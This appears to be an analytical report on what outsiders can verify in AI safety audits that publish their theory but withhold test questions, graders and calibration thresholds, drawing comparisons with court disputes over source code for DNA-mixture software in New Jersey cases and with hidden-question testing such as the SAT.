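# Published theory and proprietary evaluation algorithms in AI safety audits: what outsiders can verify

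## What an audit publishes and what it withholds

An AI safety audit examines an AI system, or the company that builds it, to tell other people whether claims about the system's safety are accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. The developer is the company that builds the system. The auditor is the person or organisation that assesses it and states a result. An outsider is anyone who has to rely on that result without having taken part in the audit, such as a hospital buying a chatbot or an insurer pricing its risks.

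Much of the technical work in an audit is evaluation, which means giving the system questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* distinguishes evaluations of what a system can do, for instance in hacking or biology, from evaluations that check for bad behaviour such as lying. In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". However, Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is no standard for what a rigorous audit involves, and evaluators told NPR that no standard governs what their reports include or leave out.

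Many auditors publish the theory behind a test, meaning what it measures and how they define the scores, but withhold the questions, the scoring software or the settings that turn raw scores into a verdict. Outsiders can then read how the test is meant to work and what it found, but have to trust that the auditor carried out the steps in between correctly.

### The layers of an audit

An auditor can publish or withhold each layer of an audit separately. The first layer is the property to be measured, such as a chatbot's tendency to help people hurt themselves. A written specification makes the property scorable by defining which responses count as harmful. The auditor then puts test questions to the chatbot, and a grader, which is software and often itself a language model, scores each response. Calibration means setting and checking the thresholds, weights and error corrections that turn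 those scores into a verdict. The raw results are the recorded responses and their scores. The verdict is the grade, percentage or "pass" that outsiders see.

Social scientists have long separated layers like these, because they measure abstract and contested things that nobody can observe directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, recommend four levels for AI: a background concept, a systematised concept (the written specification), the measurement instruments and the measurements themselves. They argue that machine-learning practitioners tend to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. When they do, there is no real theory to publish, and an outsider who doubts a score cannot tell whether the definition or the grader is at fault. *Position* (2025), a later version of the paper, adds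 the processes that link the levels, including "interrogation", or questioning whether the measurements are valid.

The four-level scheme groups questions, grader and calibration together as "instruments", but a partly secret audit needs them listed separately because an auditor may reveal some and not others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of ten governments and blocs, treats the rubric, the grader, the scoring settings and the method of aggregation as separate choices, each of which evaluators should document. Even small choices matter. If the model gets several attempts at each question, counting one success as enough measures something different from averaging the attempts.

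*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) is unusually explicit about which layers are open and which are closed. The benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how well a system withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past its safeguards. The main score, the "resilience gap", is the share of safe responses to plain prompts minus the share under attack.

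| Layer | Published | Withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Resistance to known text jailbreaks in a single exchange | |
| Specification | Scoring rubric and violation rules | |
| Test questions | Hazard categories and broad attack categories | Attack prompts, templates, and which attacks the test uses |
| Grader | Stages of the scoring pipeline | Component models, their prompts and decoding procedures |
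| Calibration | Measured error rates | Decision thresholds and aggregation rules |
| Raw results | Totals pooled across systems | Prompt and response records, human annotations, scoring records |
| Verdict | Each system's overall grade and resilience gap | Each system's results by hazard and by attack type |

An outsider can learn from the middle column how the test defines harm and how often the grader errs, but cannot recompute any grade. MLCommons shares the information in the right-hand column only with authorised auditors and researchers. Maple and colleagues report that one member organisation has reviewed the attack implementations so far.

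*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) offers a principled defence of this kind of division, arguing that transparency should cover procedures, governance, the credentials of the people involved and tests of validity, but not necessarily the pool of questions in current use. The argument works well for hidden questions, but much less obviously for hidden thresholds, which look like part of the procedure. Some companies disclose far less about their tests than MLCommons does. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of how people who build safety benchmarks see their use, found that companies rely heavily on internal evaluations which they rarely share or open to outside scrutiny.

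### Five questions about a result

An outsider who accepts the statement "the model passed" is accepting an answer to each of these questions:

1. Is the theory sound?
2. Does the code implement it?
3. Is it calibrated correctly?
4. Was it run as stated, with all runs reported?
5. Does the result support the safety claim?

A published theory lets outsiders fully judge only whether the theory itself is sound. Experts can read the specification and object that its definition of harm leaves something out, or that its formula rewards a model for refusing everything. Outsiders can only partly judge whether the result supports the safety claim. They can tell from the theory that a claim goes too far, as when somebody cites a test of single text prompts as evidence about a system that browses the web unattended. They cannot tell from the theory alone that a more modest claim is true, because that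 also requires a correct result.

Theory can't establish whether the code and calibration are right or whether the auditor ran the test as described, because these facts depend on particular files and runs. Problems with how runs are reported are the easiest to overlook, since the published results can mislead even when every number is accurate. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which one developer tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and then published the top scorer. The best of 27 scores will usually overstate the model's ability, even if the leaderboard computed each score correctly.

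Brundage and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which the auditor writes down the questions, metrics and success criteria before seeing results. This leaves less room to choose among runs afterwards, but an outsider still needs records to check whether the auditor kept to the plan. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep the model version, the provider, the exact code version, all settings, and full logs for both the tested model and the grader. It also asks them to label which runs were for debugging and which were final. An auditor can follow all of this advice without publishing any of the records.

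### Reproduction, verification and validation

People use "verified" loosely for three different checks, and a grader can pass one of them while failing another.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work well enough for another auditor to repeat the procedure and get the same result, but they exempt evaluation techniques that are unique to the auditor. If an audit relies on a proprietary grader, that exemption may leave another auditor unable to reproduce the result.

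Verification of software means checking that code does what its specification says. NIST's *Outline* (2025), the US standards agency's proposal for an AI testing standard, follows the quality standard ISO 9000 in defining verification as confirming that the outputs of design and development meet the input requirements. (Brundage and his co-authors use "verification" more broadly, for confirming any claim.) Validation means checking that the product meets the requirements of a particular intended use, so the validator has to know that use. For a grader, validation usually means running it on responses that people have already labelled and counting its mistakes.

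If a bug makes a grader ignore the second half of every long response, reproduction will not reveal it, because the program makes the same mistake each time. Verification should reveal it if the reviewer has the code and a specification precise enough to compare it with. Validation should also reveal it, provided that the labelled cases include long responses with the harm near the end. Validation needs no source code, because a reviewer can send labelled responses to a sealed grader and examine only its outputs. But it covers only the kinds of case that somebody thought to try, which is the reason to read the code as well.

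Code review can verify less when the grader is a language model. NIST notes that formal verification of large models is not generally achievable. A reviewer can confirm that the surrounding program passes the right text to the model, applies the right threshold and adds up the results correctly. But the model's judgement of what is harmful has no line-by-line specification to check it against, and reviewers can test it only on labelled cases.

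### One set of responses, two verdicts

An auditor might publish a rule that passes a model if under 1% of 1,000 responses are harmful, but withhold the cut-off for counting a response as harmful. Suppose the grader scores each response from 0 to 1, and eight responses score above 0.9 while another 22 score between 0.5 and 0.9. The model passes with a cut-off of 0.9, because 0.8% of responses count as harmful, but fails with a cut-off of 0.5, because the share rises to 3%. The theory, questions, responses and scores are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on whether the auditor counts those 22 responses as harmful.

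An outsider who re-runs the auditor's sealed program, set at 0.9, will get 0.8% again. A reviewer who compares the code with the published rule will find no discrepancy at either setting, because the rule mentions no cut-off. If the auditor published the cut-off, people could argue about it, but they would not know whether it was right until somebody read the 22 responses that scored between 0.5 and 0.9. If the top eight are harmful and nothing below 0.5 is, the model meets the rule only if at most one of the 22 is harmful, since two would bring the total to ten, which is exactly 1%.

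Calibration also includes correcting for the grader's known errors, and the same trouble returns there. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the set-up. People and the grader both judge a calibration set, from which the auditor estimates the grader's sensitivity $q_1$ (here, the share of harmful responses that it flags) and its specificity $q_0$ (the share of harmless responses that it passes). The false-safe rate is then $1-q_1$ and the false-unsafe rate $1-q_0$. If the true harmful share is $\theta$, the grader will on average flag a share

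$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta),$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

If $p$ is the 3% from the example and the grader catches 90% of harmful responses, a false-unsafe rate of 1% gives a corrected share of about 2.2%, and the model fails. A false-unsafe rate of 2.5% gives about 0.6%, and the model passes. In a calibration set with 200 harmless responses, those rates correspond to two and five mistakes, a difference that chance alone could produce. An outsider who reads that the auditor "corrected for grader error" therefore learns very little without the error rates and the size of the calibration set.

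The denominator in the formula, often written $J$, approaches zero as the grader gets closer to random guessing, so small errors in the estimates produce large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports a biology case in which $J$ was near zero for one of the models compared, and several correction methods ranked the wrong model ahead with high confidence. The paper recommends that evaluators disclose four things, none of which would reveal a test question: whether their results are raw or corrected, whether they calibrated the grader separately for each model, how large the calibration set was, and what their confidence intervals represent.

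Real graders shift results by amounts like those in the example, and by more. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that see from the user's point of view, measures how often a response shows an understanding of the danger in a situation. The rate was 62.7% with a cut-off of 3 on the grader's scale and 56.9% with a cut-off of 4. Three human annotators judged the same 225 query-response pairs, and their majority vote put the rate at 66.2%. The researchers chose 3 because it agreed better with the human labels, and they published the comparison, so readers can see the choice and the reason for it.

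The gap is wider in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), where graders rated the danger of each response from 0 to 3 and a rating of 2 or more counted as dangerous. In a check against 194 human labels, three automated graders rated between 32% and 55% of responses as dangerous, while people rated 15% as dangerous. When the researchers re-scored a larger set, though, the largest grader ranked the strategies under test in the same order as the smallest. A badly calibrated grader can therefore rank strategies correctly and still give the wrong result against a fixed percentage pass mark, which safety verdicts often use.

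### Four reasons for withholding

The most familiar reason for withholding parts of an audit is gaming, together with its accidental form, contamination, in which test material reaches a model's training and inflates its score. Trask and colleagues cite one study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models, and another in which the inflation grew with the amount of contamination and the size of the model. Running a test can itself expose the questions, because a developer that hosts its own model receives them in plain text. This is a reason to withhold the questions and their answers. Maple and colleagues extend it to the grader, arguing that developers can optimise against an open one. It is a weaker reason to withhold calibration, because a developer who learns that the cut-off is 0.9 gains little unless it can also run the grader, or a close copy, on its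 own model's responses.

Brundage and colleagues point out that biosecurity test questions and answer keys may contain information that should not be widely published. The raw results can be more dangerous, since the transcript of a successful attack includes the harmful answer. Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm. That standard is sensible for weapons questions, but it doesn't justify hiding thresholds or error rates, because publishing them wouldn't show anyone how to hurt people.

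Trade secrets are a different reason for withholding material, because disclosing them would harm a business but not the test or the public. Trask and colleagues note that the developer's code for running the model and the auditor's code for evaluating it may both contain intellectual property. For the auditor, this reason applies most directly to the grader and the calibration, the layers that decide the verdict in the cut-off example. Auditors can fairly argue that nobody will pay to build a good grader if competitors may copy it the next day, but this gives outsiders no reason to believe that the grader works.

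The last reason for withholding details is the security of the audited system. A detailed account of how a safeguard fails also shows people how to defeat it. Maple and colleagues consider the risk greatest where an attack works on many systems, or where anyone can download the model and the developer cannot patch every copy. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies already withhold details of their chemical, biological and nuclear threat models for this reason. It applies to raw results and detailed breakdowns of the verdict, but it is also easy to apply too broadly. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in AI companies, he reserved Anthropic's right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, though not findings that were merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law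 at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

### Secret from whom

Each of these reasons justifies secrecy towards some people and not others, and auditors who plead "confidentiality" in general tend to blur this.

Auditors have reason to keep test questions from the developer, who could otherwise game the test. A public body can hold the questions. Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*, describes a programme that tests models on blind data in a sequestered environment. The secrecy can also be temporary. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes keeping tests secret until the evaluation and publishing them afterwards, with cryptographic fingerprints of the questions and answers fixed in advance to reveal any later substitution. This approach requires a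 constant supply of good new questions and weakens comparisons between models given different tests. The developer also has secrets to protect, above all the model's weights, so each party to an audit may be withholding something from the other.

Dangerous content and system security are reasons to keep audit material from the public, but the developer often has the material already because its own model produced it. Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary and the auditor's attestation that it is fair. Outsiders would learn the audit's scope and conclusion but would have to trust the auditor's calibration.

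A supervising body, such as a regulator, a court or a board that oversees auditors, trains no models, sells no graders and can be bound by a duty of confidentiality. None of the four reasons justifies keeping the code, the cut-off or the labelled cases from such a body, except that every additional holder of a secret might leak it. That risk is serious for a pathogen question and small for a number like 0.9. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body might have a separate auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access, which could answer the questions about code, calibration and runs without publishing anything sensitive. Outsiders would then be trusting the inspector instead of the auditor, and would need to know at least who inspected the work, which layers they saw and what they found.

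## DNA-mixture software: published mathematics and undisclosed source code

Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret DNA samples that are too faint or too mixed for an analyst to read unaided. The makers of these programs have published their statistical methods but withheld the source code, usually as a trade secret. Defendants have contested the secrecy for more than a decade. This report starts with DNA software because some judges ordered the makers to disclose their code, which left a record of what reviewers found.

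In DNA-mixture cases, the laboratory reports a result, like the auditor in an AI audit, the software scores the evidence, like the grader, and the defendant is the outsider. Of the four usual reasons for withholding details, only commercial secrecy really applies. A DNA sample can't be trained to pass the test, and the code wouldn't teach anyone to make a weapon. The courts have therefore had to weigh only commercial secrecy against the need to check a result.

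In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, ruled that a murder defendant could have an expert examine the code of TrueAllele, a DNA-mixture program. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, Judge Marc Lemieux (2025) admitted results from a competing program, STRmix, after defence experts had inspected its code.

### What the software calculates

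A person inherits one version (allele) of the DNA from each parent at every location (locus) that a laboratory examines. The laboratory copies the DNA many times and records the alleles as peaks on a chart. If one person left plenty of DNA, an analyst can read the chart directly. In a faint sample, however, an allele can be missing ("drop-out"), a stray fragment can add one that doesn't belong ("drop-in"), and copying creates small false peaks beside the real ones. In a mixture, the chart also doesn't show which person each peak came from.

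The software deals with this uncertainty by comparing two explanations of the chart. Under $H_1$, the suspect is one of the contributors. Under $H_2$, an unknown and unrelated person takes the suspect's place. If $E$ stands for the observed peaks, the likelihood ratio is

$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}.$$

Suppose the suspect has alleles 12 and 14 at one locus, but the sample shows only 12. If the suspect contributed, allele 14 must have dropped out, and the program might give that pattern a probability of 0.2. If a stranger contributed, the pattern might have a probability of 0.02, which makes the ratio for this locus 10. If two other, independent loci give ratios of 20 and 0.5, the combined ratio is 10 × 20 × 0.5 = 100, so the observed peaks are 100 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if a stranger did.

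The likelihood ratio is not the probability that the suspect contributed. If the other evidence left 1,000 equally likely candidates, then even with a ratio of 100, the odds would be about ten to one against the suspect.

The formula is public and uncontroversial, but the 0.2 comes from the program's model of drop-out. With a different setting it might be 0.05, and the ratio for that locus would fall from 10 to 2.5. A fourfold change at each of five loci would change the overall ratio by a factor of about a thousand. Nathan Adams, a systems engineer who advised the defence in Pickett's case, told the court that programs like TrueAllele have dozens or hundreds of such parameters. An outsider who has read the published mathematics knows how the program combines these numbers, but may not know how the code produces each one.

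A real mixture allows too many combinations of genotypes for a program to check them all. Lemieux describes how STRmix instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program starts from a random combination and moves step by step towards combinations that explain the peaks better, treating the first 100,000 accepted steps as a warm-up. Because the steps are random, two runs of a sound program can give somewhat different ratios.

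Laboratories also differ in their protocols, models and assumptions. In *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for NIST, Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) conclude that no sample has a "single, true likelihood ratio". This makes the software hard to check from outside, because there is no correct ratio to compare its output with.

### State v. Pickett

In April 2017 two police officers saw two men fire into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The police arrested Corey Pickett and another man a few blocks away and recovered two handguns and a ski mask. Traditional DNA analysis identified Pickett as the main contributor to two specimens from the mask, but the samples from the guns were too poor to analyze this way. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, the Pittsburgh company that makes the TrueAllele software. TrueAllele linked Pickett to one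 of the guns and to the mask, and didn't identify the other man in any sample.

At the time, New Jersey's courts used the Frye test, under which novel scientific evidence is admissible only if experts in the relevant field generally accept the science behind it. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code of the version used in the case, the outside code libraries it relied on, and the records of its design, testing, bugs and changes. It also requested the raw data behind the validation studies, including every false inclusion and false exclusion.

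Perlin replied that the code was irrelevant to the case and valuable to competitors, since at least ten other groups had developed similar software. He said the company had long ago published its method, had supplied over thirty validation studies and publications, and let people test the program online. The code ran to about 170,000 lines of dense mathematical text, and he estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years.

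Cybergenetics did offer an inspection. The two sides' proposals differed mainly in whether the expert could do any real work during it.

| | Cybergenetics' first offer | Defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Time and place chosen by the company, with a supervisor and video recording | Stand-alone computer supplied by the company |
| Notes | Handwritten only, and surrendered to the company | Notes, screenshots and short extracts of relevant code |
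| Tools | No compiling or running of the code | Any software necessary for the review |
| Readers | A defence expert with no interest in competing products | People bound by the order, with no interest in competing products |
| Penalty for a breach | Automatic $1,000,000 | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful breaches |

Adams objected that he couldn't review a large program rigorously unless he could run it and email biologists and statisticians about what he saw. Prosecutors later moved the inspection to their own office and let the expert keep his notes, but they still insisted on the automatic penalty and wanted the defence to carry $3 million of liability insurance. The trial judge refused the defence's request in June 2020.

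The Appellate Division reversed that decision in February 2021, mainly because the validation studies did not address the defence's question. The judges found 36 such studies of TrueAllele, none of which had examined the code. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology had said in 2016 that independent scientists should establish both whether the methods behind such programs are valid and whether the software implements them correctly.

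The judges also doubted that the studies were independent. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six and gave professional guidance on the seventh. Eighteen courts elsewhere had refused to order a review of TrueAllele's code. The judges called these rulings a "house of cards" because the courts had relied largely on Perlin's testimony and the same studies, and many had cited an early Pennsylvania ruling without examining the question themselves.

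The judges also gave a reason specific to this kind of software. A likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, whereas a breathalyser reading can be checked against a blood test. They concluded that the closest substitute was to read the code and see whether it did what the science required.

The argument about the studies is slightly overstated, because validation can expose faulty code without anyone reading it. The non-profit Upturn raised an objection that is harder to answer when it told the court that the version of TrueAllele used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the prosecution had cited. A successful test of an earlier version cannot rule out a bug introduced later.

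Under the ruling, defendants get the code only if they show a particular need for it. The judge weighs whether the request has a rational basis (including expert support), how specific it is, how the court can protect the maker's intellectual property, and anything else peculiar to the case. Pickett met that test, and the state's attorney general had conceded at the hearing that disclosure would not harm the prosecution's case.

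The appellate judges left the details of the protective order to the trial judge but indicated what they preferred. They had found no other case with an automatic penalty like the one Cybergenetics wanted, and noted that a model order used in California patent disputes imposes no financial liability. They thought the threat of contempt proceedings and professional discipline could deter leaks instead, and considered it reasonable to exclude anyone with an interest in competing software. Perlin's own estimate that reading the code would take eight years showed that inspecting it with only pen and paper would not amount to a review.

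In *Pickett*, the appellate judges therefore settled who could see the code and roughly on what terms, but sent the question of whether TrueAllele was reliable back to the trial court.

### The faults in FST and STRmix

The judges in *Pickett* relied heavily on the history of two other programs. One was the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. The office resisted disclosing the code until a federal judge ordered it to. Adams then examined the code and found that it did not follow the method used in FST's validation studies.

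One undocumented function in FST removed loci from the calculation. According to the code extract the Appellate Division cites, it removed a row of data whenever certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. Users got no notice of this from the program or its published descriptions. In the three-locus example above, removing the locus with a ratio of 0.5 would double the total from 100 to 200, because that locus counted in the suspect's favour. Removing a locus that counted against the suspect would have the opposite effect, but computer scientists who advised the court said that the function tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The opinion gives no figure for the size of the error. After the code came to light, New York announced that it would phase out FST.

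FST had been through several validation studies, and defence groups argued that the function showed such studies to be inadequate. It may show only that a study cannot catch later changes, since the opinion mentions a suggestion that the office added the function after a validation study. If so, another round of testing might have caught it, but an outsider would still have needed the code, or at least an honest record of changes, to know that there was anything new to test.

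The evidence about STRmix is more mixed. New Zealand's Institute of Environmental Science and Research (ESR) and Forensic Science South Australia developed the program. The computer scientists Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews told the Appellate Division that a review had revealed at least thirteen coding faults. One fault, which had been in the program for nearly three years, affected 60 criminal cases in Queensland, and laboratories had to issue new likelihood ratios in 24 of them.

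The judges called these "false results in sixty cases", which overstates their evidence. They also cited a newspaper report that the likelihood ratios in the original and new statements appeared to be the same. A fault that makes a laboratory redo its work is serious, but it may not have changed the strength of the evidence against anybody.

STRmix's makers also dispute how the faults were found. In a 2017 commentary, Duncan Taylor and colleagues argued that testing had exposed them before anyone found them by reading the code. The Appellate Division accepted this, but elsewhere in the same opinion it credits independent code reviewers with the discovery. Adams, who examined STRmix's code in 2015, said he had found other potential problems that nobody could have learned about from any other source. FST is therefore good evidence for reading code, but STRmix is at least as good evidence for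 testing.

### How far testing can go without the code

The makers' best argument is that a laboratory can mix DNA from known people, run the program and check whether it gives the right answers. If it repeatedly does, the code must be at least partly right, even if nobody has read it. The professional guidelines for validating these programs call for this kind of testing rather than code review. Testing also covers the whole program at once, including interactions between distant parts that someone reading 170,000 lines could easily miss.

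A simple piece of statistics shows how much such tests can establish. If a program errs at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a program makes no errors in 300 tests, the "rule of three" puts its error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Reaching that conclusion doesn't require the code, and for many purposes the result would be impressive.

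The tests have to be independent, because 300 comparisons using the same ten mixtures provide less evidence than 300 that each use a different mixture. The tester also has to report every run, which is why the defence in *Pickett* asked for the studies' unexpected results and crash reports.

Rare faults are harder to rule out by testing. If a bug affects one sample in 1,000, then 300 tests drawn from the same mix of samples will miss it about 74% of the time. FST had a function that took effect only when a sum passed 0.97. Testing could miss a function like that for a long time if few test samples met the condition, but a reviewer who read the relevant line of code would see the condition immediately.

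The tester's definition of an error also matters. Suppose a test checks only whether the likelihood ratio is above 1 for people who contributed to the DNA mixture and below 1 for people who didn't. It would miss a bug that changed a ratio from 100 to 200, although a jury might take the higher number more seriously. To catch this kind of exaggeration, the tester also has to check the size of the ratios.

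Testers can do this without knowing the true ratio for any sample. For people who did not contribute, the average likelihood ratio from a correct model can't exceed 1:

$$\sum_E P(E \mid H_2)\,\frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \le 1.$$

In the long run, therefore, at most one non-contributor in 1,000 should receive a ratio of 1,000 or more. If a tester compares 10,000 known non-contributors with a varied set of mixtures and 50 reach that level, when no more than about ten should, the program is overstating the evidence. Testers can check a large batch of likelihood ratios in this way, even though the judges in *Pickett* were right that nobody can check a single one against a true value.

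Testing is weakest for very large likelihood ratios, which are the most likely to persuade a jury. By the rule of three, a tester would need about three million independent comparisons with no failures to show that fewer than one non-contributor in a million receives a ratio of a million. The tester could easily simulate enough people, but would still be comparing them with a limited collection of real mixtures.

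These conclusions hold only for conditions like those tested. Butler (2024), in *Summarized Information from Publicly Accessible Validation Studies, Proficiency Test Results*, a companion to the NIST review, says good validation results should increase confidence in a method for casework samples similar to those in the study. Three hundred error-free results on two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA would be weak evidence that a method works on a trace of DNA from four relatives.

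This issue arose in *Caneiro*, where the victims and the defendant belonged to one family and shared more alleles than strangers would. The defence claimed that Bode Technology, the private laboratory that ran STRmix, had never tested it on mixtures in which one person supplied less than 5% of the DNA. The prosecution pointed to testimony that Bode had tested some mixtures with contributions as low as 3%. People can settle such a dispute by checking the validation records, but only if they are given access to them.

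### Whether the public can see the test data

Before a laboratory uses one of these programs, it runs its own validation study, on its own equipment and with its own settings. For outsiders, this study bears most directly on calibration. Butler reports that the FBI's quality standards have required peer-reviewed publication of the scientific principles behind a method, but not of the validation data or even a summary of them. He adds that the guidelines list the kinds of test a laboratory should run but offer little guidance on how well the program has to perform, so each laboratory decides that for itself.

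Few of the validation studies that laboratories have done on probabilistic genotyping software are public. Butler lists 20 publicly accessible summaries, while prosecutors in *Caneiro* said that 84 American laboratories had validated STRmix alone.

NIST's draft review, published in June 2021, concluded that there was "not enough publicly available data to enable an external and independent assessment" of how reliable DNA-mixture interpretation is. The draft encouraged laboratories to publish their validation data and to take part regularly in studies that compare laboratories. ESR (2021), the New Zealand institute behind STRmix, objected that this was a "novel requirement". Several laboratories told NIST's review team that inspectors already reviewed their studies as part of accreditation, and invited the team to look at the data privately.

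After receiving 63 sets of comments, Butler and colleagues reworded that finding for the final version in December 2024, but they kept the principle that foundational data should be publicly accessible so that interested parties can judge its soundness for themselves. They also declined the laboratories' invitation for NIST staff to examine the data in private. Outsiders would then have had to trust the NIST staff who had seen the data instead of the laboratory.

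That is a demanding position, since a private inspection by a body with no commercial interest would still be of some use to a defendant. But trade secrecy is a poor reason to refuse publication here, because a table of known mixtures and their likelihood ratios contains no source code. Genetic privacy is a better reason, and Butler accepts that laws and protections for research participants limit what laboratories can release.

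In the final review, Butler and colleagues also consider it inappropriate to calculate one overall reliability figure for these programs and quote it in court, even with plenty of public data, because too many things vary between cases. These include the number of contributors, the amount of DNA and the overlap between people's alleles. A court needs the program's record on samples like the one in front of it.

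### State v. Caneiro

The case of Paul Caneiro is the clearest test of what access to the code achieves. Prosecutors accused him of killing his brother, his brother's wife and their two children in November 2018. Bode examined thirteen items with one version of STRmix, and the New Jersey State Police later analysed two samples with a newer version. Caneiro's lawyers moved to exclude the results in March 2022.

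This time the defence saw the code. In May 2022 the court told the two sides to draft a protective order, and they agreed on its terms in August. The defence had estimated that the review would take a day, but it took three, from 1 to 3 November. When the newer version became part of the dispute, the court signed a second order, and defence experts inspected that code in May 2024.

In February 2023 the New Jersey Supreme Court replaced the Frye test of general acceptance in criminal cases with a broader standard, similar to the one in federal courts. Judges now weigh general acceptance alongside other factors: whether a method has been tested, its error rates, peer review, and the standards that govern its use. This change helped the side with more test results. The defence replied that nearly all the peer-reviewed papers on STRmix came from its developers, their close colleagues, or scientists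 at laboratories that had bought it.

The defence also argued that STRmix was a safety-critical system, meaning that its failure could do irreparable harm, and that no court should rely on it until independent engineers had put it through formal verification and validation. The defence's experts included Adams and Heimdahl, who had both argued in *Pickett* for opening TrueAllele's code.

After twelve days of testimony and argument, Lemieux ruled on 6 March 2025 that the jury could hear the STRmix evidence. He found the program fundamentally reliable, reliable as the two laboratories had set it up, and reliably applied to the samples in the case. He left weaknesses in particular samples to be addressed in cross-examination.

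His account of the code review makes the remedy look less effective than *Pickett* might have led people to hope. He wrote that the computer scientists had called a comprehensive review essential, but that none of them had completed one for the hearing. They had looked at the supporting documents, "called it lacking, and gone no further". Prosecutors, however, said that the defence's experts had carried out several source-code reviews and found no bugs, and that STRmix's makers keep a list of every known coding fault, with how it was discovered and how they fixed it.

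These accounts are consistent if the experts inspected parts of the code without finishing a full review. In that case, "no bugs found" is only weak evidence that the code is sound. In a three-day visit, reviewers can find something as conspicuous as an undocumented function if they happen to look in the right place, but they can't establish that a large program follows its specification throughout. The court did recognise that prosecutors had to produce evidence that STRmix worked, even if the defence failed to prove it unreliable. But the unfinished review still counted against the side that had asked for it, which shows that a right to inspect code is much less useful without the time, money and tools to exercise it.

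The ruling also leaves *Pickett* intact, because *Pickett* concerned access to code, while *Caneiro* concerned whether a court could admit the results once the defence had that access. The trial began in January 2026. New Jersey 101.5's *Paul Caneiro found guilty in brutal quadruple murder trial* (2026) reports that jurors took less than five hours to convict him on all charges. El Diario NY's *Mató a 4 parientes por dinero* (2026) reports that he received a life sentence in May. The conviction and sentence provide little evidence about STRmix's code, because prosecutors had other evidence, including money transfers from a trust account linked to his brother's life insurance.

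## Public design with hidden questions: the SAT, face-recognition tests and private AI leaderboards

The makers of DNA-mixture software kept their code secret to protect a business. People who run AI tests have a better reason to keep their questions secret, which is to prevent contamination. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, makes the fullest case for this secrecy. It illustrates the problem with GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones, probably because it had memorised the older problems in training.

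Truong and colleagues propose dividing a benchmark into design and content. They would publish the whole design and hide the content. The design consists of the property the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that its scores reflect that property. The content consists of the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether a response matches the key, and the procedure for combining the scores on individual questions into one number.

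When a test's design is public, people can argue about whether it measures the right thing without seeing the questions. Hiding the questions matters more for AI than for people, because a developer that hosts its own model can keep a copy of every question, while a student remembers little of an exam. The owner of a hidden test therefore has to keep replacing its questions.

But the decision rule and the aggregation procedure are part of the scoring, so the proposal hides much more than the questions. In the earlier example, where a model passed with a cut-off of 0.9 and failed with one of 0.5, the cut-off would be secret. Truong and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They list "scoring thresholds" among the things to hide but elsewhere include "scoring criteria" and "scoring methods" in the public design, so an auditor could cite the paper in support of either policy.

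### When unpredictable scoring reduces gaming

The argument for hiding some of the scoring draws on economic models of people who try to please an assessor. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies applicants who can make themselves look better without becoming better, like a student who retakes the SAT until the score is high.

In one of their examples, half the applicants are qualified and half are not. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and an unqualified applicant can pass for a qualified one but loses 0.5 by doing so. If the assessor accepts everyone who looks qualified, all the unqualified applicants fake it, because they gain more than they lose. Everyone is accepted, and the assessor is right only half the time. Suppose the assessor instead announces that applicants who look unqualified will still have a 50% chance of acceptance.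 Faking now raises an applicant's chance from 50% to 100%, a gain worth 0.5. That only equals the loss, so nobody fakes. The assessor accepts all the qualified applicants and half of the others, and is right 75% of the time.

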